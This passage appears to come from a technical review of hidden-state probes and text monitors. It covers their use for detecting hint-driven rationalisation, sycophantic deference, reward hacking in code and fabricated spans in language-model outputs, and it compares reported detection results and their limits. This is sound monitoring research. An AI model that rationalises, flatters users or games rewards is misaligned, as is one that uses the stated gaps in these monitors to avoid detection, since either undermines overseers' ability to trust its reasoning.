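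But the probe could detect how easily the model is swayed on a given question. Suppose the model follows every hint on half of the four-option questions and no hint on the other half. Each question in the first half then produces three motivated cases and one aligned case, while each in the second half produces one aligned case and three resistant ones. A probe that detects only which half a question belongs to would have an AUC of 0.75 for motivated against aligned cases and 0.90 for motivated cases against all others. Real questions don't divide so neatly, but general uncertainty about the answer could explain much of a result between 0.65 and 0.82.

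The probe could also compare the hint with the model's first guess. If the hidden state before the reasoning already contains both, a mismatch predicts that a response that follows the hint will be motivated rather than aligned. A linear probe can't test whether two separately represented options match, which may be one reason the nonlinear probes do better at this stage. A warning based on a mismatch could still be useful, but it would not show that the model was planning its justification.

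After the reasoning, the correctness of the answer gives another shortcut. If a model gets 70% of four-option questions right on its own and follows every hint, its aligned answers will be right 70% of the time but its motivated answers only 10% of the time, because most hints that contradict its own answer are wrong. Correctness alone would then give an AUC of 0.80. GPT-5-nano could use the same shortcut, though perhaps less well than a probe on the model itself.

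*Catching rationalization in the act* has no baseline for either the model's uncertainty or the correctness of its answer. Computing the AUC separately for each question would help by removing differences between questions. Using only hints that point to the correct answer would also help, because every motivated and aligned answer would then be correct.

### Other methods on the same kind of task

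Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues made the second of these changes. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, they describe a set of tasks for testing ways of analysing chains of thought. In one task, Qwen3-32B is told that a Stanford professor thinks a certain answer is right, and the detector has to determine whether the model deferred to the professor or reached the answer independently. When the professor could be wrong, text monitors reached an AUC above 0.96, often just by checking whether the answer was correct, so in the final version the professor is always right.

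In a similar task, a user gives an opinion on a moral dilemma before asking the model to judge it. Ivanova and colleagues generated 50 responses to each dilemma with the opinion and 50 without it, so the labels depend less on chance than if they came from a single pair of runs. They labelled agreement as sycophantic only if the agreement rate was below 15% without the opinion and rose by more than 30 percentage points with it. This still leaves some label noise. If agreement rises from just under 15% to 45%, the model might have agreed anyway in nearly a third of the responses labelled sycophantic.

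They compared eight methods: three kinds of probe, a classifier based on word frequencies, and GPT-5.2 used as a text monitor in four ways. They scored each method by multiplying the share of positives it flagged by the share of negatives it did not flag, so random guessing scores at most 0.25. For the two hint tasks, they adjusted the share of positives flagged to allow for answers the model would have given without the hint.

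| Task | Test data similar to training | Different kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| User's opinion | Few-shot GPT-5.2 0.83, linear probe 0.81 | Probes and monitors near chance; word frequencies fell least |
| Professor's answer | GPT-5.2 0.77, linear probe 0.66, word frequencies 0.65, attention probe 0.60 | Attention probe 0.67, GPT-5.2 without examples 0.46, word frequencies 0.40 |

The attention probe's lead on the professor task is based on only 20 questions, although the model answered each many times. On the opinion task, AUCs fell less than these scores did, which means much of the collapse came from thresholds that were no longer suitable.

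Ivanova and colleagues also measured the model's uncertainty by interrupting its reasoning after each sentence, making it state an answer, and computing the entropy of its probabilities over the options. On the new kind of question in the opinion task, this entropy alone had an AUC of 0.83, competitive with the best methods. So a detector could do well by finding cases where the model was unsure and the opinion swayed its answer, without detecting a distinct process of rationalisation. A probe for rationalisation should at least beat this baseline.

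No method did best on all seven main tasks. All the probes had AUCs above 0.90 on new material when predicting whether the model would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens, while GPT-5.2 predicted "yes" for nearly every case. The text monitors did better than most probes at judging whether a trace was unusually long for its question. Almost every method was close to chance at recognising reasoning that led to an answer the model rarely gives. The probes and the word-frequency classifier came out slightly ahead on average, but seven varied tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion.

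### When the answer is settled

In the simplest account of rationalisation, the model settles on an answer early and then writes an argument for it. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tests how early models settle on answers to ordinary questions without hints. The researchers trained attention probes to predict the model's final answer from the hidden states up to any given token. They compared the probes with making the model answer immediately and with asking another language model to infer the answer from the reasoning so far. The main models were DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B.

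On MMLU, where many questions test recall, the best attention probes predicted the final answer with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the reasoning. Probes could often predict it from the start, well before the written reasoning revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together.

Later reasoning on MMLU also seems to change few answers. When Goodfire stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's answer, the model generated 68% fewer tokens and kept 97% of its accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, the same method cut tokens by 33% without reducing accuracy.

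A model that settles on an answer early isn't necessarily rationalising. It may recall the right answer at once and then write out correct reasons for it, with no hint to hide. Goodfire calls such reasoning "performative" and says the term doesn't imply deception.

Pointwise probes did much worse. Goodfire's linear probes on single tokens never exceeded 32% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The hidden states contained information about the answer, but a linear probe could recover little of it from any single token.

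*Catching rationalization in the act* trained probes to identify the hinted option at different points in a trace and found a similar gap in the middle of the reasoning. For Qwen on MMLU questions with an expert's hint, accuracy at one middle layer was 99% at the start, fell close to the 25% chance level in the middle, and rose to 95% at the end. A pointwise probe that looks for the hint's influence would therefore have little signal to detect over much of the trace. The model may still be using the hint there, since attention can retrieve it from the prompt at any time.

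Words such as "wait" would make poor span labels for a change of mind. Goodfire found them twice as often in responses where the probe was less confident, but individual instances didn't reliably coincide with a shift in the probe's prediction.

### The shape of the score curve

Even if no single token's score is reliable, the way the score changes over the response may still be informative. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, score a response after every token and classify the resulting curve. Their probes predict whether a reasoning model's final response will be harmful or whether its answer to a mathematics problem will be wrong. They haven't tested the method on rationalisation.

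Like Fujikawa and Sato's detector, the probe takes the maximum of each learned feature, but at each point on the curve it uses only the tokens so far. The score can fall as well as rise, because high values of some features lower it. Without this pooling, the score changed by an average of 0.26 between consecutive tokens, too much to give a readable curve. Probes on the last token alone also had an average AUC of 0.72 for harmful responses, compared with 0.93 for maximum pooling and 0.91 for averaging.

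A second classifier then uses summary features of the curve, such as its mean, maximum, trend, variability and final value. The baseline is the ordinary probe, which takes each feature's maximum over the whole text and produces one score. The table gives average AUCs on two sets of harmful and harmless prompts, with the ordinary probe always trained on WildGuardMix:

| Test set | Models | Ordinary probe | Curve classifier trained on WildGuardMix | Curve classifier trained on Aegis |
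|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Five Llama and Qwen models | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| WildGuardMix | Two Gemma models | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Aegis | Five Llama and Qwen models | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Aegis | Two Gemma models | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The curve adds little where the ordinary probe already works. Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested 112 combinations of model, training set and test set, and found an average gain of 0.217 in the 34 where the ordinary probe's AUC was below 0.70. Some of these gains come from correcting a probe that does worse than chance. Where its AUC is 0.38, for example, reversing its scores would give 0.62. Part of the gain in the last column also comes from access to labelled Aegis examples.

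The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the curve's shape, because the second classifier's inputs also include the curve's mean and maximum. The features that mattered most for harmfulness suggest that shape contributes, since they included the curve's last value and the ratio of that value to its maximum. A low ratio means the score peaked and then fell, as it might when a model considers a harmful request and then refuses. The maximum would be the same if the model went on to comply.

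Cases where the reasoning looks safe but the response is harmful are the most like rationalisation. At a 5% false positive rate, both the ordinary probe and the curve classifier caught only about 40% of the cases where reasoning and response didn't match. The curve classifier did better in six of eight comparisons, but the groups were too small for a significant difference.

Curves helped less consistently in mathematics. They raised the AUC by an average of 0.063 when Chrabąszcz and colleagues left one type of problem out of training at a time. They gave no gain for the five Llama and Qwen models when the classifiers were trained on one mathematics dataset and tested on another. The classifiers also came close to their best performance after the first 5% of the reasoning. The model would not have written most of its mistakes by then, so the classifiers were probably detecting that the problem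 was hard for it.

### Finding the step where reasoning fails

In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can find where a trace goes wrong, which is a different task from predicting that it will end badly. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. To label the location without annotators, they split each trace into steps of at least 400 tokens, restarted the model from various points, and recorded how often it still reached the right answer.

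In this made-up example, each success rate comes from eight continuations:

| After step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest rate from here on | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

The failing step is the first one at which the rate is 0.1 or below and stays there, which here is step 4. Step 2 doesn't count because the trace recovers afterwards. About 39% of the 4-billion-parameter model's incorrect traces had a failing step partway through. In more than half of all incorrect traces, the model had almost no chance from the start, and in the others it could still have succeeded at every point tested.

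The failing step is defined using later success rates, so a probe that scores text as the model writes it may not have enough information to identify that step. Subhnil and colleagues gave their main probe the easier task of picking the most likely failing step from a finished trace. The probe is a small transformer that reads the trace's hidden states at one position per step. They trained it directly on 8,971 traces, each with a labelled failing step.

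The baseline uses only the number of steps. For a trace with L steps, it predicts step f × (L − 1), rounded, where f is a single number fitted on other problems. If f = 0.75, it picks step 15 in every 21-step trace. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two steps of the labelled step.

| Test | Probe | Length-only rule | Runs in which the probe won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, 2,289 traces | 46.3% | 46.9% | 0 of 10 |
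| 4B model, 818 traces with separate labels | 42.9% | 44.6% | 0 of 5 |
| 8B model, a different probe | 42.9% | 50.3% | 0 of 5 |

The probe for the larger model learned to predict success rates instead of the failing step. Averaging five of the 4B probes did beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training settings, so the hidden states may contain a little information about the failing step's location beyond what length provides.

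Even a correct prediction is imprecise, because a window of two steps on either side covers five steps, or at least 2,000 tokens. A pointwise probe is supposed to pick out individual words.

Subhnil and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was right, giving every step the answer's label. It had an AUC of 0.81 on both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier using 11 simple text features. But its score barely changed at the failing step, so a threshold on the score would not find that step. On the 8B model, the predicted chance of a correct answer was 3.5 percentage points lower at the failing step than at other steps, and only 0.5 points lower than at steps in a similar position in the trace. On the 4B model, the difference from steps in a similar position was too small to detect.

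Better data might improve the results. An extraction error made the probes read hidden states up to 512 tokens too early for each step, and for about half the traces, the reading for the last step came from an earlier step. The labels are also noisy, because each success rate comes from only 4 to 16 continuations. Subhnil and colleagues think the noise matters more than the extraction error.

Restarting the model from different points in a trace is a slower alternative to a probe. A search that tested an average of 6.6 points per trace came within two steps of the labelled step 80% of the time. This figure isn't comparable with the probe's accuracy because the search used the same success rates that define the labels. At four to eight continuations per point, the search requires roughly 26 to 53 partial reruns per trace.

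The same idea could supply the missing labels for where rationalisation occurs in a trace. Researchers could take a motivated trace, cut it off after each sentence, remove the hint from the prompt and let the model continue. When the cut comes early, the model should often return to the answer it gives without the hint. The label would go on the sentence after which the model rarely returns to that answer, because the written argument alone is then enough to keep it on the hinted one. A probe trained on these labels would still have to outperform a rule based on length.

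## What scoring tokens separately misses, and the methods that score spans or sequences

A probe that scores each token separately can do little to detect rationalisation, where the evidence may not lie in any particular token. It also has trouble with fabricated names and dates, a much easier case. It can flag one wrong phrase as several disconnected pieces, or the clearest evidence may appear a few tokens away from the error. Researchers have tried to address these problems with classifiers that use several tokens, whole spans or several layers. Most of the measured gains over a simple probe are small, and some of the methods only work on a finished response.

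### Fragmented flags and missed beginnings

Suppose a fabricated phrase has three tokens, and the probe's pre-sigmoid sums for them are +2, −0.5 and +2. These sums are log-odds, so a positive one means fabrication is more likely than not. Thresholding each token separately gives the labels 1, 0, 1, and a reader sees two fabrications instead of one.

A conditional random field (CRF) avoids this by scoring the whole sequence of labels at once:

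S(y) = Σ_i e_i(y_i) + Σ_{i≥2} t(y_(i−1), y_i)

P(y | h) = exp(S(y)) / Σ_{y'} exp(S(y'))

Here e_i(y_i) is the evidence from token i for its label, and t is a learned score for each pair of neighbouring labels. The sum in the denominator runs over every possible label sequence y'. In the example, let e_i be the log-odds if the label is 1 and zero if it is 0, and let each switch between 0 and 1 cost 1 point. The leading sequences are:

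| Labels | Evidence | Switches | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 66% |
| 1, 0, 1 | 4.0 | 2 | 2.0 | 15% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 5% |

Joint scoring therefore labels the whole phrase as fabricated. Adding up the probabilities of all label sequences in which the middle token has the label 1 gives that token a probability of 0.73, compared with 0.38 when it is scored alone.

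The Viterbi algorithm finds the best label sequence without listing all 2^500 possibilities for a 500-token response. Each term in S(y) involves at most two neighbouring labels, so the algorithm can go through the text once, keeping only the best sequence ending in each label at each token. This takes a few additions per token.

The switching penalty can also erase correct flags. In the sentence about Marie Curie, the score of 0.91 on "71" corresponds to log-odds of about 2.3. Flagging only that token requires a switch into the span and a switch out, and subtracting a penalty of 1 for each leaves 0.3, barely above the 0 for flagging nothing. With a penalty of 1.2 per switch, the total would fall below 0, and the CRF would miss the wrong date. A CRF trained mostly on long spans may learn a penalty that is too high for one-token errors.

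Later tokens can change earlier labels, too. If a phrase starts with log-odds of −0.5 and continues with +2, the first token is labeled 0 until the second one arrives. The sequence 1, 1 then totals 1.5 and beats 0, 1, which totals 1. A system that displays flags while the model is writing must either wait a few tokens or revise what it has already displayed.

Sequence classifiers often use three tags instead of two. B marks the first token of a span, I marks its remaining tokens, and O marks everything outside. In the Curie sentence, "18" gets B, "71" gets I and the other tokens get O. The B tag shows where a new span starts when two spans are adjacent. A CRF can also rule out impossible sequences, such as an I directly after an O, by giving that pair a very low score.

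Gupta and Buscaldi used these tags to compare five classifiers on hidden states from three small models. The simplest is a five-layer network that classifies each token separately. Two others add a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the sequence in both directions, and one of these two ends with a CRF. Another puts an attention layer between the BiLSTM and the CRF, and the largest uses BERT, a pretrained text encoder, followed by a CRF. The table gives F1 for the two tags that mark hallucinations. The top row shows the F1 a classifier would get by giving every token that tag, calculated from the number of tokens with each tag.

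| Classifier | B: SmolLM2 | B: TinyLlama | B: Mistral | I: SmolLM2 | I: TinyLlama | I: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tag for every token | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Each token separately | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| BiLSTM | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| BiLSTM and CRF | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| BiLSTM, attention and CRF | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
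| BERT and CRF | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

Inside spans, no other method beats scoring each token separately by more than 0.01. The 0.80 for TinyLlama is less impressive than it looks because more than half of the tokens in that test set are inside hallucinated spans.

Adding a CRF to the BiLSTM raised precision at onsets for all three models, from 0.29 to 0.42 on SmolLM2 and from 0.25 to 0.38 on Mistral. But recall on SmolLM2 fell from 0.40 to 0.24, and F1 went down slightly for every model. A stricter threshold on the plain BiLSTM might have had a similar effect.

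A follow-up run supports this suspicion. Gupta and Buscaldi repeated part of the SmolLM2 experiment with randomly chosen layers and reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. For onsets, the area expected by chance is 0.024. The CRF again raised precision, from 0.32 to 0.49, but the area fell from 0.31 to 0.25. The classifier that scored each token separately had the largest area of the four tested, at 0.38. The random layers also gave better F1 than the layers selected for the main experiment, so the choice of layers mattered at least as much as the choice of sequence model.

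Sequence models helped more in some of the tests where one model processed another's text. When Gemma 2 processed Mistral's responses, onset F1 was 0.16 when tokens were scored separately and 0.35 with a BiLSTM, and the CRF added nothing further. This gain may not replicate, because the Mistral test set has only 57 onsets and every result comes from one training run.

A simple rule could also join flagged tokens separated by one unflagged token, which gives 1, 1, 1 in the example above without any training. It makes sense to compare a CRF with this rule before adopting the CRF.

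### Evidence at a different token

An annotator marks the words that are wrong, but CH-Wang and colleagues point out that the clearest signal may come before or after those words. A probe that scores each token separately can use earlier evidence only if the language model's attention has copied it into the current hidden state.

CH-Wang and colleagues' attention-pooling probe gives the classifier direct access to earlier tokens. For token i, it computes a weighted average of all the response's hidden states so far and applies the usual linear probe to the result:

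α_ij = exp(q · h_j) / Σ_{k≤i} exp(q · h_k)

h̄_i = Σ_{j≤i} α_ij h_j

p_i = sigmoid(w · h̄_i)

The learned vector q determines how much weight each token receives. It has as many dimensions as the hidden state, so the probe has about twice as many parameters as a linear one. The probe needs no new labels, and it works during generation because it uses only past tokens. A program can update running totals of the weights and the weighted states at each token instead of recomputing them from the start.

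This probe resembles a pointwise one in that its pre-sigmoid sum is a weighted average of the sums that a pointwise probe with the same w would compute for each token. The weights are the attention weights, whereas plain averaging weights every token equally.

The average makes short errors hard to isolate. If 99 ordinary tokens each have a sum of −3 and a raw weight exp(q · h_j) of 1, a fabricated token that follows with a sum of +3 makes the pooled score positive only if its raw weight is above 99. If its weight is 110, the probe flags the fabricated token and the next ten ordinary ones, because the large weight stays in the average. The probe works well for deciding whether a response contains an error so far, which is how CH-Wang and colleagues mostly used it, but it is less suited to showing where the error ends.

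Their span-level results fit this analysis. The scores are span F1 with partial credit:

| Probe | News summaries | Dialogue | Restaurant descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, best layer | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Attention pooling, best layer | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Linear, all layers combined | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Attention pooling, all layers combined | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

Pooling over earlier tokens improves a single-layer probe by 0.02 on two tasks and not at all on the third. Combining linear probes from all layers does just as well without pooling. CH-Wang and colleagues expected that nonlinear probes might help, since different hidden units could detect different kinds of hallucination, but they did not test this at the span level.

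None of these probes can use evidence that appears after the token being scored. A probe trained with each label shifted two tokens later could use evidence from those two tokens without extra computation, but it would flag each token two tokens late.

There is some evidence that a detector should wait until a claim is complete before scoring it. Han, Band and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden states of standalone factual claims in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*. Probes on a claim's last token did better than probes on its first or second-last token. The first token's poor result is expected, because that token can't contain much about whether the claim is true. The evidence for waiting is the last token's advantage over the second-last.

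### Locating a span before judging it

Smoothing the scores or waiting a few tokens doesn't explicitly define which tokens should be scored together. A span-level detector has to group tokens into a span, then give that span one score.

Goodfire's pipeline in *Features as Rewards* does this in two stages for Gemma-3-12B. The localisation probe is a small transformer that reads layer 20 and can look back up to 256 tokens. For each token, it predicts whether the token belongs to the same entity as the one before it. In the Curie sentence, the correct prediction for "71" is yes, because it continues "18", and for "18" it is no, because "in" isn't part of the date. Taken literally, this rule can't mark a one-token entity, because it has no pair of tokens to link. That may not matter much, because Goodfire's entities include whole claims as well as names and dates.

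Once an entity ends, the classification probe applies attention to all of the entity's hidden states and predicts whether the entity is hallucinated. It can therefore use the last token of a date when scoring the first. The delay is usually short, since the system needs only the next token to detect that the entity has ended.

The pipeline needs labels for true entities as well as false ones, because the localisation probe has to find both. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about 5 million entities from 76,849 responses and checked each one twice with web search. When the two checks disagreed, Goodfire recorded the entity as having insufficient information. Unlike Obeso and colleagues, Goodfire didn't count these entities as hallucinations, so fewer obscure but true facts should be labelled positive.

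The classification probe had an AUC of 0.94 on entities that Gemini had marked. In actual use, it classifies the spans that the localisation probe finds, and it reads hidden states from a model that Goodfire had further trained to hallucinate less. In that setting, with a threshold of 0.7, the pipeline had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56. Goodfire's typical response has about 65 entities, 15 of them unsupported. At these rates, the pipeline would catch about 8 of the 15 and raise one or two false flags.

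This is a more realistic test than an AUC on supplied spans. It doesn't show how much of the missing recall comes from badly located entities, because the threshold and the change of model also affect recall. Goodfire describes the two-step design as critical to a reliable detector. A builder who already has a pointwise probe could check this claim by running the probe and the two-step detector on the same unmarked text, at the same number of false flags per response.

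The pipeline also works during generation. When the classification probe flags an entity, the system prompts the model in a separate context to maintain, correct or retract it, and can insert the answer into the text before the model continues. Goodfire reports that the pipeline caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and that the model corrected 22% of those and properly retracted 36%. About a third of all hallucinations were therefore resolved directly, and most of the rest went undetected.

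### Predicting a set of spans

Tags and links between neighbouring tokens can't represent overlapping claims. In "Marie Curie was a Polish-French physicist who won two Nobel Prizes", her name belongs to both the claim about her profession and the claim about her prizes. If only one is false, "Marie Curie" would need two different labels.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, deal with this by predicting a set of spans directly. They adapted the idea from DETR, a system that finds objects in images. Their main version works on Qwen3-14B:

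1. Average each token's hidden states at layers 22, 24 and 26, and compress them from 5,120 dimensions to 512.
2. Pass the compressed states through a small transformer, so that each token's representation includes context from the rest of the response.
3. Start with 32 learned vectors, called span queries. Attention layers combine each query with information from the tokens and from the other queries.
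4. From each query, predict a start, an end, the probability that it corresponds to a real span, and an uncertainty score between 0 and 1.
5. Discard the queries whose probability of being a real span is below 0.5.

Two queries can predict overlapping spans because each has its own start and end.

Training is harder than for a tagger, because nothing determines in advance which query should predict which annotated span. At each step, Zhang and colleagues give every pairing of a query with an annotated span a penalty based on how far apart the boundaries are, how wrong the uncertainty score is, and how confidently the query predicts a real span. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the set of one-to-one pairs with the lowest total penalty.

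Suppose query 1 has a mismatch score of 1 for "Warsaw" and 2 for "1871", while query 2 has scores of 2 and 6. Choosing the lowest-scoring pair first would match query 1 to "Warsaw" and leave query 2 with "1871", for a total of 7. The Hungarian algorithm finds the lowest total, 4, by matching query 1 to "1871" and query 2 to "Warsaw". The loss then trains each matched query towards its span and trains the unmatched queries to predict no span. Only one query can match each span, so this discourages duplicate predictions.

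On Qwen3-14B, SpanUQ's uncertainty scores had an AUC of 0.939, and the average across five training runs was 0.930. A small neural network that scored each span from the same kind of features reached 0.881, even though Zhang and colleagues gave it the correct span boundaries.

The advantage may be smaller than these figures suggest. In Zhang and colleagues' study of layers, a small neural network on the average of the same three layers reached 0.904. The evaluation also matches predicted spans to annotated ones before scoring them. If it uses the same matching rule as in training, the match depends partly on how close the predicted uncertainty is to the label. When predictions overlap, this would favour the more accurate ones and raise SpanUQ's AUC.

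One test used human judgements instead of the automatic labels. Five annotators checked 2,000 spans using outside sources and found 18.6% to be false. When the 20% of spans that SpanUQ scored as most uncertain were removed, 10.5% of the rest were false. Removing the same share using scores from the small network with correct boundaries left 12.8% false, and using token entropy left 15.2%. SpanUQ's advantage over a simpler probe is therefore real but modest on this measure, unless the matching affects this comparison too.

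SpanUQ also located 97% of the annotated spans, with a precision of 86%. A match requires only 30% overlap, measured as the shared tokens divided by all the tokens in either span, so a prediction covering three tokens of a ten-token claim would count as correct. Even with this lenient threshold, the best simple rule, a moving 20-token window, found only 70% of the spans, with a precision of 61%.

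A tagger with B, I and O tags did far worse than SpanUQ, with an F1 of 0.08 compared with 0.91. Zhang and colleagues blame overlapping claims, which the tags can't represent. But that limitation should make a tagger predict too few spans, and this one predicted about 165,000 when there were only about 31,000 to find. Its output was probably badly fragmented, which better training or a CRF might have fixed, so the comparison is weak evidence against taggers in general.

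SpanUQ can only run on a finished response, because it predicts each boundary as a fraction of the response's length. It has about 25 million parameters and takes less than 50 milliseconds per response, which adds under 3% to generation time. Its fixed number of queries could be a problem for long answers. Zhang and colleagues' responses contain about 16 spans on average, but Goodfire's contain about 65 entities, which is twice the number of queries.

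### Scoring standalone claims

Han and colleagues classify each claim separately from the response it appeared in. After the model finishes writing, GPT-4o-mini splits the text into short standalone claims and records which tokens each one came from. A language model then processes each claim by itself, and a probe classifies the hidden state at the claim's last token. The system colours the original tokens according to the result. If two claims share a token, the system assigns it to the first claim.

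This approach suits relational errors. The statement "Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize together with her husband Pierre" contains everything needed to judge it, and the probe reads a hidden state that comes after the whole statement. But the probe no longer reads the original hidden states, so it can't use any signal that depended on the surrounding text.

Han and colleagues trained their probes on claims from general factual answers and tested them on claims from biographies. The AUC rose with model size, from 0.73 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama to 0.76 for a 405-billion-parameter one. The probes did better than semantic entropy and about as well as the strongest methods that compare repeated samples, with up to 100 times less computation. On claims written by GPT-4o-mini, which none of the probes were trained to monitor, the AUC ranged from 0.62 to 0.71.

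These AUCs are lower than those of Obeso and colleagues' pointwise probes, but this is weak evidence about whether scoring claims works better or worse than scoring tokens, because Han and colleagues started from far fewer prompts, with a minimum of 25 topics for training, and tested on a different kind of text than they trained on. To measure the effect of using standalone claims, a researcher could score the same claims in the original response, using the hidden state at the last token of each claim's span, and compare the two probes.

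This approach still takes substantially more computation than a pointwise probe, because the splitting model has to write out every claim and another model has to process each one. The second model can be smaller than the one that made the claims. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B had an AUC of 0.77 on claims by the 405-billion-parameter model, slightly better than a probe on the larger model.

### Several layers at once

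A single-layer probe can miss information that is easier to read at another depth. The simplest remedy is to average a token's hidden states over a few layers, or join them into one long vector, before applying the probe. Cross-layer attention instead learns which layers to use for each token:

β_il = exp(q · h_i^(l)) / Σ_m exp(q · h_i^(m))

g_i = Σ_l β_il h_i^(l)

Here h_i^(l) is the hidden state of token i at layer l, and the probe classifies g_i. This is the same calculation as attention pooling, but over layers instead of earlier tokens. The detector still scores each token separately, so it works during generation and needs no new labels. Hidden states often differ greatly in size between layers, so the builder should normalise each layer's hidden state first. Otherwise a layer may get a large weight just because its numbers are large.

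Attention can also cover tokens and layers together. Goodfire's classification probe puts each token's hidden states from layers 20 and 30 in one list as separate items, so it attends over ten items for a five-token entity.

ACT-ViT (2025) goes further and uses the full grid of hidden states across tokens and layers. It is named after the vision transformer, a network that processes an image in patches, and uses the grid in place of the image. A pattern that moves across layers as the text continues would be visible in the grid but not in any one token or layer. Gupta and Buscaldi note that ACT-ViT learns from the hidden states of several language models together and gives one judgement per response, so it doesn't replace a detector that has to locate errors. The grid is also large, with about 66 million numbers for a 500-token response from a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, compared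 with 2 million for a single layer.

Adding layers seems to help only a little. Zhang and colleagues tested small neural networks on different layers of Qwen3-14B, which has 40:

| Layers | AUC |
|---|---|
| 24, the best single layer | 0.897 |
| 19, 29 and 39, averaged | 0.899 |
| 22, 24 and 26, averaged | 0.904 |
| 20 to 26, averaged | 0.904 |

Joining the hidden states into one vector gave almost the same results as averaging them. Han and colleagues found no significant improvement from using groups of five layers, and CH-Wang and colleagues gained similarly little from using every layer. Neighbouring layers probably contain much the same information, because each layer only adds to the hidden state it receives. Choosing one layer carefully captures most of the benefit. If more layers can be used, a few around the best one are a sensible choice.

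### What the labels prevent

All these methods change how a detector turns hidden states into a prediction. They can recover information that a linear probe on one token misses, but they can't correct errors in the labels they are trained on.

SpanUQ's labels show the difference clearly, because Zhang and colleagues checked them by hand. To avoid fact-checking every claim, they had the language model answer each prompt 20 more times. Claude Opus 4.6 split the original answer into claims and judged whether each new answer supported a claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The label is the share of contradictions among the answers that took a position:

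u = contradictions / (supports + contradictions)

If 14 of 20 answers support a claim, 3 contradict it and 3 don't mention it, the claim gets a label of 3/17, or about 0.18. Like semantic entropy, this label measures consistency rather than truth, so an error that the model repeats in all 20 answers gets a label of 0.

Of the 2,000 spans that people checked, 291 had labels of at least 0.5, and 77.7% of those were false. Among the 1,709 spans with lower labels, 8.6% were false, which is about 147 of the 373 false spans. A detector that copied the labels perfectly and used a threshold of 0.5 would therefore miss 39% of the false spans. The hidden states may differ between a fact the model has learned and an error it repeats, but training on these labels pushes the probe to give both a low score.

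Boundary labels have a similar problem. When annotators disagree about how much of a phrase to mark, a CRF learns where those particular annotators tend to begin and end a span. If a marked span starts before the error is detectable, as with "in 1871", no detector that works during generation can reliably find the start of the span.

A builder can estimate which limit matters more by comparing the probe with an additional annotator, as CH-Wang and colleagues did. If the two score about the same, as they did on restaurant descriptions, money would probably be better spent on clearer guidelines or more annotators per example than on a more elaborate classifier. If the annotator does much better, a richer readout or more training data is worth trying.

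Labels for reward hacking and rationalisation usually don't mark which tokens show the behaviour, so a sequence model's token scores would be as hard to check as a pointwise probe's.

### Choosing a detector

The methods differ more in what they require than in their measured accuracy:

| Method | Labels for training | Delay | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRF on token scores | Marked spans | None if the system can revise earlier flags, otherwise a few tokens | A few additions per token |
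| BiLSTM or BERT with a CRF | Marked spans | Until the response ends | A second, smaller network over the whole response |
| Attention pooling over earlier tokens | Marked spans | None | One more multiplication of vectors per token |
| Averaging or attention over layers | Marked spans | None | Reading several hidden states per token |
| Goodfire's two stages | Marked spans for both true and false entities | Until the entity ends | A small transformer, plus attention over each entity |
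| SpanUQ | Claims with positions, and 20 extra answers per prompt | Until the response ends | A network of about 25 million parameters |
| Standalone claims | Claims checked by search | Until the response ends and a model splits it | A model to write out the claims and another to process them |
| ACT-ViT | One judgement per response | Until the response ends | A network over every token and layer |

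Producing the labels is a large part of the cost of SpanUQ. For each language model monitored, it takes about 40 GPU-hours and $1,000 in calls to the judging model, which is still cheap compared with having people annotate about 290,000 spans.

The choice depends mainly on what the behaviour looks like in the text and how soon the system has to act:

| Behaviour | Available labels | Permitted delay | A reasonable first choice |
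|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated names, dates and numbers | Marked spans | None | A linear pointwise probe on a well-chosen layer |
| Fabricated names, dates and numbers | Marked spans, true and false | A few tokens | Goodfire's two stages |
| False connections between real entities | Checked claims | Until the response ends | A probe on standalone claims |
| Claims the model answers inconsistently | Repeated answers, with no fact-checking | Until the response ends | SpanUQ |
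| Reward hacking in code | One judgement per attempt | Until the turn ends | The average of the highest token scores, as in Jiang and colleagues' work, plus simple checks of the files |
| Rationalisation | Answers with and without the hint | Until the reasoning ends | A probe on the whole trace, compared with the model's uncertainty |

A pointwise probe is a sensible baseline for every row with marked spans, because the builder can train it on the same data in minutes. If the probe misses whole entities, a CRF is unlikely to help, since joining labels adds no evidence about a phrase whose tokens all score low. More varied training data or another layer would be better to try. If the probe finds the right entities but breaks them into pieces, a rule for joining nearby flags may be enough.

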